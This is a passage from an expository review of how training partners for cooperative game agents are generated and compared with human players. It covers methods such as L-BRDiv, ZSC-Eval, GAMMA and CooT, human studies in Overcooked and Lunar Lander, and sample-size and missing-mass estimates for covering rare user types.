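Self-sabotage is a more serious problem. A partner can lower its reward with the wrong responses by refusing to cooperate with them. To do so, it has to recognize the right response, for example by an opening sequence of moves, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls a handshake. A new agent can learn to work with such a partner only if it happens to make the right moves while exploring. The population scores well for diversity, but the agent spends its training learning handshakes that no human player would use.

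*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two players who earn a reward if their actions match. The second player also has a third action that takes a point from both of them whatever the first player does. If developers train the second player to lower the first one's reward, it always chooses the third action, and the first player has nothing to learn.

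Lauffer and colleagues require every partner's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that somebody might play. The third action is never a best response, so the adversary can only use the useful action that doesn't match. The first player then learns to mix its two actions equally, which guarantees an average reward of 0.5 with any partner who meets the requirement. To enforce the requirement, they train each partner solely to earn reward with a helper agent called a manipulator. The manipulator learns to play in ways that steer the partner towards the policy the developers want, and they discard it after training.

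Other methods keep the incompatibility objective but make sabotage harder. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, also trains partners in situations reached by mixing two conventions, so that they keep cooperating after an unexpected start.

Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, think developers shouldn't exclude self-sabotaging partners, because a real teammate might behave that way. This is a fair point about people. A customer who types the wrong order number is not giving the best response to any agent, so a strict rationality requirement would exclude an ordinary mistake. But handshakes are a poor model of human error, so deciding which irrational partners to include requires evidence about how people behave.

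### How L-BRDiv searches

Rahman and colleagues' own method, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed α with a set of conditions. The developer chooses a number of pairs, K, and the algorithm starts with K random partners and K random responses. Let R(i, j) be the average reward when response i plays with partner j. For any two different pairs i and j, the finished population has to satisfy

R(i, i) ≥ R(j, i) + τ

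R(i, i) ≥ R(i, j) + τ

where τ is a small positive margin. The first condition makes response i the best of the K responses to partner i. Duplicates fail it because they earn the same. The second makes partner i the one with whom response i earns most. Six pairs give 60 conditions.

Each condition has its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm repeatedly picks a response and a partner at random, has them play, and uses the result to improve its estimates of R. It then adjusts the policies to raise the reward of matching pairs and to lower the reward of mismatched pairs in proportion to the weights. Every ten updates it adjusts the weights, raising those whose conditions don't yet hold and lowering the others towards zero. In the corner game, this pushes duplicate partners apart more and more strongly until the four partners head for different corners. The push then stops,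 although some mismatched pairs still earn 6.

L-BRDiv found all four corners in this game, but BRDiv and LIPO did not. In a game with three actions, L-BRDiv found all three best responses, while the other two methods found two. The hardest test was a foraging game in which two players must collect three objects together, in any of six orders. L-BRDiv found five of the six orders in three of four runs and four in the other.

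Rahman and colleagues then trained an agent with each method's partners and tested it with six to fifteen kinds of hand-written partner, depending on the game. L-BRDiv's agents earned significantly more in all three games. In a version of the corner game where every corner was worth the same and mismatches earned nothing, all the methods found the four responses, and BRDiv's agent did slightly better.

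The researchers knew the minimum coverage sets of these small games and set K to their sizes, 3, 4 and 6. Nobody knows the right K for a kitchen with human cooks. The second condition can also exclude responses that only weak partners need. Suppose response i earns 5 with its own partner and 7 with a more skilful one. A different response would earn 10 with the skilful partner. The weaker partner needs response i, but their pair fails the condition, so response i is left out unless the search finds a stronger partner who also needs it.

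### Choosing test partners with ZSC-Eval

ZSC-Eval applies the same idea to testing. ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, or cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without further training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues first create candidate partners by varying the partner's reward. In Overcooked, a partner might gain 10 points or lose 20 for taking an onion from the dispenser, lose 20 for delivering a soup, or gain a tenth of a point for standing still. At most three of these weights can be nonzero, and the game's own reward still counts toward the total to discourage sabotage. A partner that loses 20 points for every dish it picks up will leave the dishes to its teammate.

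Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained each candidate with a teammate that received the normal reward and served as the approximate best response. They produced up to 194 candidates and discarded any that couldn't deliver a soup even with that teammate.

To choose a varied set, they count how often each kind of event happens when the best response plays. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product of their counts: multiply the two counts for each event and add up the results. For two responses with counts x and y, the determinant of the similarity matrix is

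determinant = (x·x)(y·y) − (x·y)²

Suppose one best response puts 6 onions in pots and fetches 1 dish per game, a second puts in 5 onions and fetches 1 dish, and a third puts in 1 onion and fetches 2 dishes. The determinant for the first two is 37 × 26 − 31² = 1. For the first and third it is 37 × 5 − 8² = 121, so a tester with room for two partners would choose the partners who require the first and third responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this score best-response diversity, or BR-Div.

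There are about 2 × 10²¹ ways to choose 15 partners from the 176 candidates in one of their kitchens, too many to check. They therefore use a determinantal point process, which draws each set with probability proportional to its determinant. They draw repeatedly and keep the highest-scoring set. They also add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners, for a total of 20 or 30 partners per kitchen.

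The determinant also has flaws. Doubling every count in the example multiplies it by 16, so responses with higher counts raise the score even if they are no more distinct. If the designer lists ten kinds of event, every set of more than ten responses has a determinant of zero.

The last step is to score the agent. Earning 40 points may be excellent with a clumsy partner and poor with a skilled one, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues divide the agent's reward with each partner by the best response's reward with the same partner. They call the result best-response proximity, or BR-Prox. An agent that earns 100 when the best response earns 200 scores 0.5, and one that earns 36 when the best response earns 40 scores 0.9.

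They combine the scores with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters before averaging. This makes the result more stable, but it is a bad way to find out which partners an agent fails with. If an agent scores 0 with 4 of 20 partners and 0.9 with the rest, the interquartile mean is 0.9, while the ordinary mean is 0.72.

### Agreement with human players

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also had 145 people aged 18 to 35 play with their agents, in tests covered in the next section. The table ranks five training methods by their results with people, with ZSC-Eval's partners, and with proxies, which are models trained to imitate recorded human play. Hidden-utility self-play creates its training partners from varied rewards, much as ZSC-Eval does. Fictitious co-play uses independently trained partners saved at different stages of training, and COLE keeps adding partners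 to deal with incompatibilities.

| | Coordination Ring: people | ZSC-Eval | Proxies | Counter Circuit: people | ZSC-Eval | Proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 0.90 | 0.90 | | 1.00 | 0.60 |

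ZSC-Eval did better than the proxies in one kitchen and equally well in the other. But with only five methods, swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. COLE came fourth and self-play last in every column, so the columns differ only in the order of the top three methods, which a random ordering would get right one time in six.

Later results from the Coordination Ring kitchen are less encouraging. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with ten partners chosen by BR-Div, and then with 36 people. The agent trained by hidden-utility self-play had the highest score on BR-Prox, ZSC-Eval's measure, at 0.49, but earned the fewest points with people, 40.5 on average. The researchers' own agent, CooT, had a BR-Prox of 0.47 and averaged 63.5 points with people. The simulated scores were noisy, and the order of the top three agents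 changed when the researchers drew a different set of partners. People also played eight games in a row with each agent, which may have favored CooT because it adapts over several games.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

CooT addresses the problem of recognizing the partner. Wang, Chuang and colleagues recorded games between 36 partners and their best responses, then trained a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to predict the best response's next action from the last five games with the same partner. CooT's BR-Prox averaged 0.57 over five kitchens, compared with 0.44 for hidden-utility self-play. With a new partner, it improved over roughly the first 15 games, which may be longer than a human user is willing to wait.

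Ni and colleagues estimate the number of responses instead of fixing it in advance. They measure the similarity of two pairs of agents that trained together by swapping partners between the pairs and dividing the reward after the swap by the reward before it. In the corner game, a top-left pair and a bottom-right pair have a similarity of 12/18, or 0.67, while the two top corners have a similarity of 0. A clustering algorithm then groups the partners by similarity and determines the number of groups. They train one response for each group and have the agent infer which group a new partner belongs to. In Overcooked, this worked better than training a single agent with all the partners, and its advantage grew with the number of training partners.

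ROTATE, from 2025, looks for partners with whom the current agent has high regret, which is the best response's reward minus the agent's. In the opening example, an agent that has learned only A has a regret of 9 with partner 4 and 6 with partner 5, so ROTATE would choose partner 4 first. Once the agent has also learned B, its regret with partner 5 is 2. Unlike the minimum coverage set, regret therefore accounts for how much reward the agent loses when it lacks a response.

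*JaxAHT* (2026) compared these approaches on five game tasks, giving each method the same amount of training and tuning its settings separately. No method was best on every task. ROTATE, CoMeDi and fictitious co-play did best overall, although fictitious co-play does nothing to make its partners require different responses. BRDiv and L-BRDiv did less well, even though they had generated some of the test partners. The advantage L-BRDiv showed in small games in 2023 apparently has not carried over to larger ones.

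### What the best responses leave out

Every score in this section depends on computed best responses. *JaxAHT* trained a best response to each test partner for 10 million steps, and the results were still unreliable. Agents that had trained with many partners sometimes earned more with a partner than its supposed best response did, probably because some partners are hard to learn from when they are the only training partner. Underestimating the best response's return makes BR-Prox too high.

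Poor training can also make partners look more different than they are. If two partners behave almost identically but the response trained for each fails with the other, the responses may be brittle. *JaxAHT* therefore also checks whether a classifier can distinguish the partners' games.

*CooT* excludes partners whose best response earns nothing, because the ratio would then require dividing by zero. This removed one of the ten test partners in each of three of its five kitchens. Some of these partners may be impossible to help, but for others the training algorithm may just have failed to find a response that works, and excluding those removes the hardest cases from the test.

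The results also depend on the events the designer lists. ZSC-Eval's partners can like or dislike onions, dishes and standing still. None of them copies what a teammate did last time or gets annoyed when the teammate blocks the way, because no listed event describes these reactions. If people react in these ways and that calls for a different response, BR-Div can't show that the response is missing.

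No person would ever follow most possible policies, so much of a minimum coverage set may be irrelevant to real users. The set also doesn't show how often an agent will meet each kind of partner. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that training for new partners requires both a diverse pool of partners and a probability for each, and that researchers often neglect the probabilities.

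The experiments in this section all used games, but a developer could try a cheap version with a conversational agent. For the shop, the developer might write three strategies, such as acting at once, asking for missing details first, and confirming every request, and run each with 1,000 simulated customers. At the 23 cents per conversation that Yao and colleagues paid for a simulated customer, this would cost $690, plus the cost of the agent and any repeats needed to average out luck. Customers for whom the same strategy works best can count as one kind for this purpose, even if they write very differently. The test compares only strategies the developer thought of, so it would miss customers who need a different one.

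## Game-playing partner populations compared with human players

Counting best responses can show which partners an agent should practise with, but not whether people play like those partners. Since 2019, researchers have built partner populations in several ways and had people play with agents trained on them. Most of these tests report the joint reward of the person and the agent. This is weak evidence of coverage, because a team can score well if the agent does nearly all the work or the person learns to work around its habits. Only one of the studies below, from October 2026, includes a calculated distance between the partners and people.

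### Self-play and a cloned cook

Carroll and colleagues compared three agents in all five Overcooked kitchens. The first had trained with copies of itself, the second in a population of three agents that learned together, and the third with a model they had trained to imitate recorded human play. An agent that trained with this model from the start tended to let it do all the cooking, so in four of the kitchens they started the third agent with self-play and gradually switched it to the model.

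The participants were 60 people aged 20 to 59, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person played one game in each kitchen, with the same agent each time. The agent trained with the cloned cook scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted people's moves. They used cross-entropy, the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the move the person actually made. Worse predictions give higher values: cross-entropy is 0.69 if P is always one half and 6.9 if P is always one in a thousand. The self-play agents and the population of three were poor at predicting people's moves, while the cloned cook was fairly good. This comes close to measuring coverage, since partners who almost never make people's usual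 moves can't prepare an agent for those moves. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cloned cook helped less in two kitchens because it imitated people badly there.

Some of the mismatch was visible in play. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while people filled the bottom one. In another, it acted as if everybody would walk around the kitchen in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

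### Partners saved during training

Fictitious co-play, the method in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, needs no recordings of people playing. The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and saved each one before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. These 96 versions became the training population. Different starts produce different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, and the early versions take the place of beginners.

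Including early versions of the partners in training greatly improved the agent's results. When tested with a model trained to imitate human play, an agent trained with all 96 versions delivered 10.6 soups per game, while one trained with only the 32 finished versions delivered 4.7. With untrained partners, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the design of the partners' networks brought no further improvement.

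The researchers then had 114 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. On average across the five kitchens, people delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other, including one trained with a cloned cook. They also preferred it as a partner. Removing the early versions from training again made the agent worse.

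The study provides less evidence about coverage. People used the kitchens' two pots almost equally, with a difference of 0.14 on a scale where 1 means using only one pot. The fictitious co-play agent scored 0.11, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot. But this comparison measures the finished agent, not the 96 partners it trained with. An agent could learn to use both pots from partners who each use only one, provided they don't all use the same one.

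### Partners from a generative model

Even 96 partners leave gaps, which Liang and colleagues tried to fill with a method called GAMMA. One neural network compresses the record of a game into 16 numbers. A second network uses those numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next move. Choosing 16 new numbers at random creates a partner that may differ from every player in the data, and the agent trains with a new partner in every game.

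The researchers tested nine agents with 80 people recruited through Prolific in two difficult kitchens. In Counter Circuit, cooks can pass onions across a counter. Multi-Strategy Counter adds tomatoes, and one wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table shows the average reward agents earned with people after training either directly with each kind of partner or with partners from a generative model of the same data.

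| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Generative | Multi-Strategy Counter: direct | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum entropy and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

The generative model raised the reward in seven of eight direct comparisons, and the increase was significant in six. The best agent used a model of the maximum-entropy partners adjusted to fit human recordings. In the paper's table, it beat the best earlier method by 20% in Counter Circuit and by 9% in Multi-Strategy Counter, where the difference isn't significant. The paper's text gives 60% and 43%, which don't follow from the figures in the table.

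The CoMeDi population contained no partners who cooked with tomatoes, so neither agent learned any strategy that used them, and both did badly in the kitchen that had tomatoes. The generative model could vary the strategies in its data, but it didn't add strategies that used tomatoes.

In both kitchens, the agent trained directly by fictitious co-play did worse than the one trained with a cloned cook, the opposite of the 2021 result, possibly because Liang and colleagues used 24 saved partners instead of the earlier study's 96. They also had 20 to 50 human recordings, while the earlier study had five per kitchen and split them between two cloned cooks. The ranking of these methods may depend on how many saved partners and human recordings a developer has.

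Liang and colleagues' evidence about coverage is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of recorded games, made from the 16 numbers that describe each game. The generative partners spread over more of the plot than the partners they came from, and the cloned cook occupies only part of the area that human games occupy. t-SNE mainly keeps similar games close together, so areas in the plot don't measure how much of human play the partners cover. The nearest-neighbour coverage score described earlier could be computed from the same 16 numbers, but the paper doesn't include it.

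### Searching for difficult partners

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, used the generative model of maximum-entropy partners without changing it further. In their method, GOAT, a second program called the adversary chooses the 16 numbers to find partners with high regret, estimated as the partner's reward with a copy of itself minus its reward with the agent. Because the generative model is frozen, the adversary can't train partners to sabotage the game.

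When the adversary was used to select partners only for low rewards, it mostly produced unproductive ones, such as one who stood still in a corner. Selecting for high regret avoids this, because such a partner earns nothing with its copy either. But it can overlook some beginners, such as a player who fills the pots but never serves. Two such players earn nothing together, but one might earn 60 with an agent that serves. The regret is then −60, so the selection doesn't favor this partner, even if a better agent could earn 120 with them.

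Forty people recruited through Prolific played with GOAT's agent and five other agents in the same two kitchens. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT's agent scored 38% higher than the previous best agent. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA's agent and an agent trained directly with maximum-entropy partners. Chaudhary and colleagues think that all three were close to the best possible score there. In the earlier test, however, adding human recordings had raised GAMMA's score from 81 to 91.

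A chart in the paper shows which partners the adversary chose during training. The choices moved through several regions of the 16-number space, some of them outside the region that GAMMA samples from. The chart doesn't show where human players fall in this space, so the adversary may have been exploring kinds of play that no person uses.

### Measuring the distance to human players

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) compared partners directly with people. They used a team version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

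The population consists of 45 partners trained with human-like limits. They see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, their key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to take effect, and they must wait 120 to 150 milliseconds between actions. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. Each partner has its own delays and sensitivity, drawn from ranges based on research into human reactions and perception, but all pursue the game's ordinary reward.

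Twenty people from the researchers' department and their colleagues, all new to the game, flew ten times each, alone. The 45 partners and 45 ordinary agents without the limits flew alone from the same starting positions. Simmons and colleagues described every player by 22 features, such as how long they held each key, and put these on a common scale. They then calculated the energy distance between the groups:

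energy distance = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are two people drawn at random, Y and Y′ are two partners drawn at random, |X − Y| is the distance between a person and a partner, and E stands for the average. The result is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions.

Suppose half the people hold a key for 200 milliseconds and half for 600, while every partner holds it for 400. A person and a partner always differ by 200. Two people differ by 0 or 400 with equal probability, so by 200 on average, and two partners don't differ at all. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 200 − 200 − 0 = 200, even though both groups average 400 milliseconds. If the partners were split the same way as the people, it would be 2 × 200 − 200 − 200 = 0.

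The distance from the people was 4.12 for the partners with human-like limits and 7.41 for the ordinary agents. The difference of 3.29 has a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.86, so the limits clearly brought the partners closer to the people. For the human-to-human baseline, Simmons and colleagues made 2,000 random splits of the 20 people into two groups of ten. The distance between the groups was 1.19, with an interval from 0.57 to 3.03. The limited partners' distance of 4.12 is about 3.5 times this baseline and outside the range that two groups of people would normally produce.

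The real gap may be wider than this ratio suggests, because small groups differ more by chance. With the usual estimate of energy distance, the average distance between two samples of n and m players from the same population is proportional to 1/n + 1/m. This sum is 0.2 for two groups of ten, but only 0.072 for 20 people and 45 partners. Forty-five partners who played exactly like people would then score about 0.43 on average, and the actual score of 4.12 is nearly ten times that.

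### Variation hidden by the distance

The table shows averages for six of the features, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| | People | Partners with limits | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of side-thruster press (ms) | 299 (80) | 280 (98) | 47 (9) |
| Length of main-engine press (ms) | 562 (171) | 353 (49) | 98 (42) |
| Time to correct a tilt (ms) | 286 (132) | 131 (47) | 146 (77) |
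| Share of time with nothing firing | 45% (8) | 31% (13) | 45% (6) |
| Preference for left or right | 0.34 (0.21) | 0.10 (0.04) | 0.17 (0.08) |
| Score | 77 (211) | 109 (50) | 286 (8) |

With the limits, the partners' side-thruster presses match people's almost exactly. Their main-engine presses become longer but still vary less from partner to partner than people's do from person to person. A partner one standard deviation above the partners' average holds the main-engine key for 402 milliseconds, barely longer than the 391 milliseconds for a person one standard deviation below the human average. Part of the difference in spread may be due to extra noise in the human figures, since each person's figure averages only ten flights and each partner's averages 30.

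Simmons and colleagues compared each feature by its average, by the overlap of the distributions, and by a distance between the distributions. The ordinary agents are closer to human players on all three measures for five of the 22 features. These five concern idle time, preference for one direction, and the time taken to correct a tilt. Surprisingly, the partners with built-in delays correct a tilt slightly faster than the ordinary agents, which have no such delays.

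The main-engine mismatch may be harmless in the team game, where the partner controls only the side thrusters. But the partners also press the side keys more often than people do, 1.6 times a second compared with 0.9, and people favour one side much more strongly.

The limited partners have smaller standard deviations than people on 11 features and larger ones on the other 11. They vary less on all four features that describe how the flight ends, including the score. The human players tended to either land consistently or hardly ever succeed. The standard deviation of the score is 50 points for the partners and 211 for people, so the partners probably include few players as weak as the weakest people, who might need the most help from a teammate.

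### Held-out partners as a substitute for people

Researchers usually begin with cross-play, which pairs an agent with partners it didn't train with. This can show that the agent has learned the habits of particular partners. In Simmons and colleagues' tests, a fictitious co-play agent averaged 280 points with new partners made by the same procedure as its training partners, but 233 with partners made by three other procedures. Testing with only the first group would have hidden most of that weakness.

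The score of the agent trained with human-like partners instead rose from 203 to 267, but mainly because those partners are hard for every agent to play with. With partners that neither agent had trained with, it did about as well as the fictitious co-play agent. By this measure, training with more human-like partners has therefore not yet produced a better agent, and cross-play can't show whether it would produce one that plays better with people.

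Simmons and colleagues plan to test this with 100 people, who will each fly 20 times with each of four kinds of agent. The study had ethical approval but had not taken place when the paper appeared in October 2026. It will also show whether people rank the agents in the same order as cross-play does.

In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) tested an existing agent, HiPT, and their own, IAD, with held-out artificial partners, a model trained to imitate a human cook, and 24 people from Mechanical Turk. Each cell gives HiPT's average reward, then IAD's.

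| | Artificial partners | Cloned cook | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 118, 173 | 93, 149 | 80, 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 86, 141 | 66, 124 | 136, 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 96, 115 | 78, 97 | 46, 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 38, 60 | 35, 44 | 40, 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 36, 44 | 25, 35 | 20, 35 |

Testing with artificial partners or the cloned cook identified the right winner in every kitchen, but was much worse at predicting how well people would do. With IAD, people earned 60% more than the cloned cook in Asymmetric Advantages and 38% less in Coordination Ring. The size of IAD's lead was also hard to predict. In Forced Coordination, it was 24% with artificial partners, 41% with the cloned cook and 75% with people.

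Comparing only two agents is an easy test because there is only one pair to rank. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a new method beat three others in all five test kitchens when the partner was a model fitted to human data. With 20 students as partners, it won in every kitchen except the hardest. In one of two kitchens, the ranking of the top methods with ZSC-Eval's partners also did not fully match the ranking with humans.

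Liang and colleagues chose not to use a cloned cook to compare agents that had trained with another cloned cook, because such agents can exploit flaws the two clones share. Held-out partners also tend to lack behaviors that their generating procedure leaves out, such as using tomatoes in the case of CoMeDi.

### Who the human players were

The people in these tests were mostly crowdworkers, students or colleagues of the researchers. Of Liang and colleagues' 80 players, 83% were under 38 and 6% were 49 or older. About half described themselves as new to Overcooked. Nobody in Simmons and colleagues' pilot had experience with the game, and they will recruit for the larger study through their university. Tests with such groups can show that an agent fails with people, but they provide little evidence about people who would not sign up to play a video game for a researcher.

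Researchers also exclude data from some of the people who do sign up. Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 of about 300 games. Some recordings were broken, but in many games the player mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the agent trained with the cloned cook still scored higher than the self-play agent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). They had also filtered the recordings used to train the cloned cook, removing pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone. Ahmad and colleagues dropped the six of their 30 recruits who didn't finish both sessions.

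Each of these decisions is reasonable for comparing agents, but together they remove the least skilled, uncooperative and easily bored players from the reference sample.

More games per player don't make up for having few players. Chaudhary and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for one comparison. A t-test on 40 scores per agent could produce a value that small only if the difference were more than a thousand times its standard error, so the test probably counted repeated measurements of the same people as independent. Simmons and colleagues avoid this in their comparison with people by averaging each player's flights before comparing.

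### Players who adapt

Most partner populations contain players with fixed policies, while people learn as they play. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was in the way. People noticed this and moved aside. Such learning most helps the scores of agents that don't give way, which may be why training with a partner cloned from human play had a smaller advantage with people than in simulation. The cloned partner never learns, so an agent trained with it can't find out how much a person would adjust.

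Liang and colleagues found that their players' scores rose during the test. Someone who counts as a beginner in the first game may belong to another type by the ninth, so the deployment population changes even if the same people stay in it. The change depends partly on the agent, because people learn to keep out of an inflexible agent's way but may never need to with a flexible one.

Recordings of people playing with each other don't quite represent how the same people would play with an agent. Simmons and colleagues measured solo flights so that no teammate could influence the comparison. This makes their distances easier to interpret but leaves out how people react to a teammate. The partners in their population observe only the teammate's effect on the craft, whereas a person would also see the main engine's exhaust.

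Reward also may not reveal whether the person or the agent is adapting. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, people delivered about as many soups with an agent trained in a population of learning agents as with one trained with a model that imitated human players, but they clearly preferred the second agent. They may have been compensating for the first agent's habits. To detect this, a developer would need to compare both how people play and what they score in their first and later games with the same agent.

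## How many real people a coverage estimate needs

Suppose the shop interviews 200 customers as its reference sample, sorts them into types and writes a persona for each type. The personas then have 100% support coverage against the sample, no matter how many types the interviews missed. To judge how far to trust that score, the developer needs to know how likely a sample of 200 people is to miss a group.

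### The chance of missing a group

If a group makes up a share p of the population, a randomly chosen person is outside it with probability 1 − p. When the developer chooses n people independently, the probabilities multiply:

chance of missing the group = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a group that makes up 0.5% of customers, or one in 200, a sample of 200 people has a 37% chance of containing no one from the group, even though it contains one on average. With 1,000 people the chance falls to 0.7%. Solving the formula for a 5% chance gives 598 people. For any small group, the sample size needed for a 5% chance is about 3/p.

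With 20 people, Simmons and colleagues' Lunar Lander pilot had a 36% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If each of Mehri and colleagues' 5,000 coding conversations came from a different, randomly chosen user, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 0.06% of users.

But a population usually has many small groups. If there are 20 groups of 0.5% each, a sample of 598 people misses one on average and includes all 20 only about 36% of the time. Raising the chance of including all 20 to 95% takes about 1,200 people.

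### Seeing a group and measuring it

One member is enough to show that a group exists, but not how well the agent serves it. If the agent succeeds with a share s of m people, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/m)

The margin is widest when s is 50%, where a margin of 10 points requires 96 people. Finding 96 members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population takes a random sample of about 19,200 people on average. About half of samples that size would contain fewer than 96 members, and a 95% chance of reaching 96 requires nearly 23,000 people.

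Large failures are easier to find. If the agent succeeds with 90% of customers in general but only 20% of this group, testing ten members would nearly always reveal a problem, because the agent would succeed with about two of them instead of nine. Finding ten members takes a random sample of about 2,000 people.

### Stratified sampling and oversampling

A random sample has to be large to reliably include rare people. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the population into known groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. If these numbers are proportional to each group's share of the population, a sample of 1,000 always contains five members of the 0.5% group, but five people are too few to measure anything except a drastic failure.

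Oversampling means including more people from a group than its share of the population. With 96 people from the group and 904 from everybody else, the developer gets the 10-point margin from 1,000 people instead of 19,200. An overall average then needs the weights described earlier, about 0.05 for each member of the group and 1.10 for everyone else. That average is only slightly less precise than one from 1,000 randomly sampled people, and about as precise as one from 913. But ten such groups would take up 960 places and leave 40 people to represent the other 95% of customers.

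Both methods require a list that shows who belongs to which group. The shop may know where its customers live, but it probably has no record of who tends to change their mind. Without that list, it would have to screen about 19,200 people to find its 96, although one screening question costs much less than a full test. It also can't stratify by a group that nobody has thought of. Random draws can include people from such a group, so the developer should keep part of the sample random.

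### Estimating the missing mass

The formula for missing a group requires the group's size, which the developer doesn't know if the group is missing. The missing mass, the share of the population that belongs to unseen types, is easier to estimate because the sample contains evidence about it. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gives a simple formula and credits it to Alan Turing:

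estimated missing mass = f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample, which statisticians call singletons. Suppose the shop's 200 interviews produce these counts:

| Times a type occurs | Number of types | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 10 | 10 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Three times | 3 | 9 |
| Four times or more | 12 | 171 |
| Total | 30 | 200 |

The estimate is 10/200, or 5%. The personas that scored 100% against the sample therefore cover about 95% of customers.

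This works because a customer picked at random from the sample has a type new to the other 199 exactly when nobody else shares it, which is true of 10 customers in 200. *On species richness and rarefaction* derives the result exactly. A type with share p is absent from n − 1 people with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so their average missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. The same type occurs exactly once among n people with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The average number of singletons is therefore n times this average missing mass, whatever the types' shares are.

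An estimate from a single sample can still be too high or too low by chance. For the shop, a rough 95% interval runs from 1% to 9%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred only once (singletons), so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. One more singleton would have raised it to 27%. The paper proposes moving the estimate towards 50% when singletons make up much of the sample, which made the estimate more stable in small samples with many rare types.

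If the developer wrote the personas without using the interviews, the share of interviewed customers whose type has no persona is a more direct estimate of the personas' missing mass. If all 200 customers have a matching persona, the missing mass is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. This check fails if the developer used the same interviews to write the personas, because every customer would then match.

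### Estimating how many types are missing

The Chao1 estimator, which ecologists use to count species, gives a lower bound on the number of types. With f₂ for the number of types that occur twice,

unseen types ≥ f₁²/(2f₂)

For the shop, the formula gives 100/10 = 10 unseen types, so there are at least about 40 types in all. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every type is equally common and occurs λ times on average in a sample of this size. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, then gives a ratio of λ for singletons to unseen types and λ/2 for doubles to singletons. The shop has half as many doubles as singletons, so λ is 1 and there are as many unseen types as singletons. If some types are rarer than others, more types than this are likely to be missing.

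The bound can be far below the true number. In the language-model example, Chao1 gives 2.25 unseen meanings, but Vipulanandan and colleagues built the example with 21, each with a probability of 1%. The estimate of the missing mass was much closer, at 20% compared with the true 21%. Fifteen answers give reasonable evidence of how often a new meaning will appear, but little evidence of how many unseen meanings there are.

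Schmitz and Rahmann tested Chao1 and many other estimators on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species. Chao1 often greatly underestimated the number of species when the sample contained only 1% to 5% of the population. Some more complicated methods made large errors in both directions. *Saved in translation?*, which applies Chao1 to medieval literature, argues that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate estimate. The missing mass is usually more useful to a developer than either, because it limits how much unseen types can add to the agent's average loss.

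The related Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new types a larger sample would reveal. With t times as many extra interviews as original ones, the prediction is tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − …, where f₃ is the number of types that occur three times. The shop could expect about 0.95 new types from twenty more interviews. The prediction becomes unreliable once the extra interviews outnumber the original ones.

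### Repeated users, labelling errors and finer types

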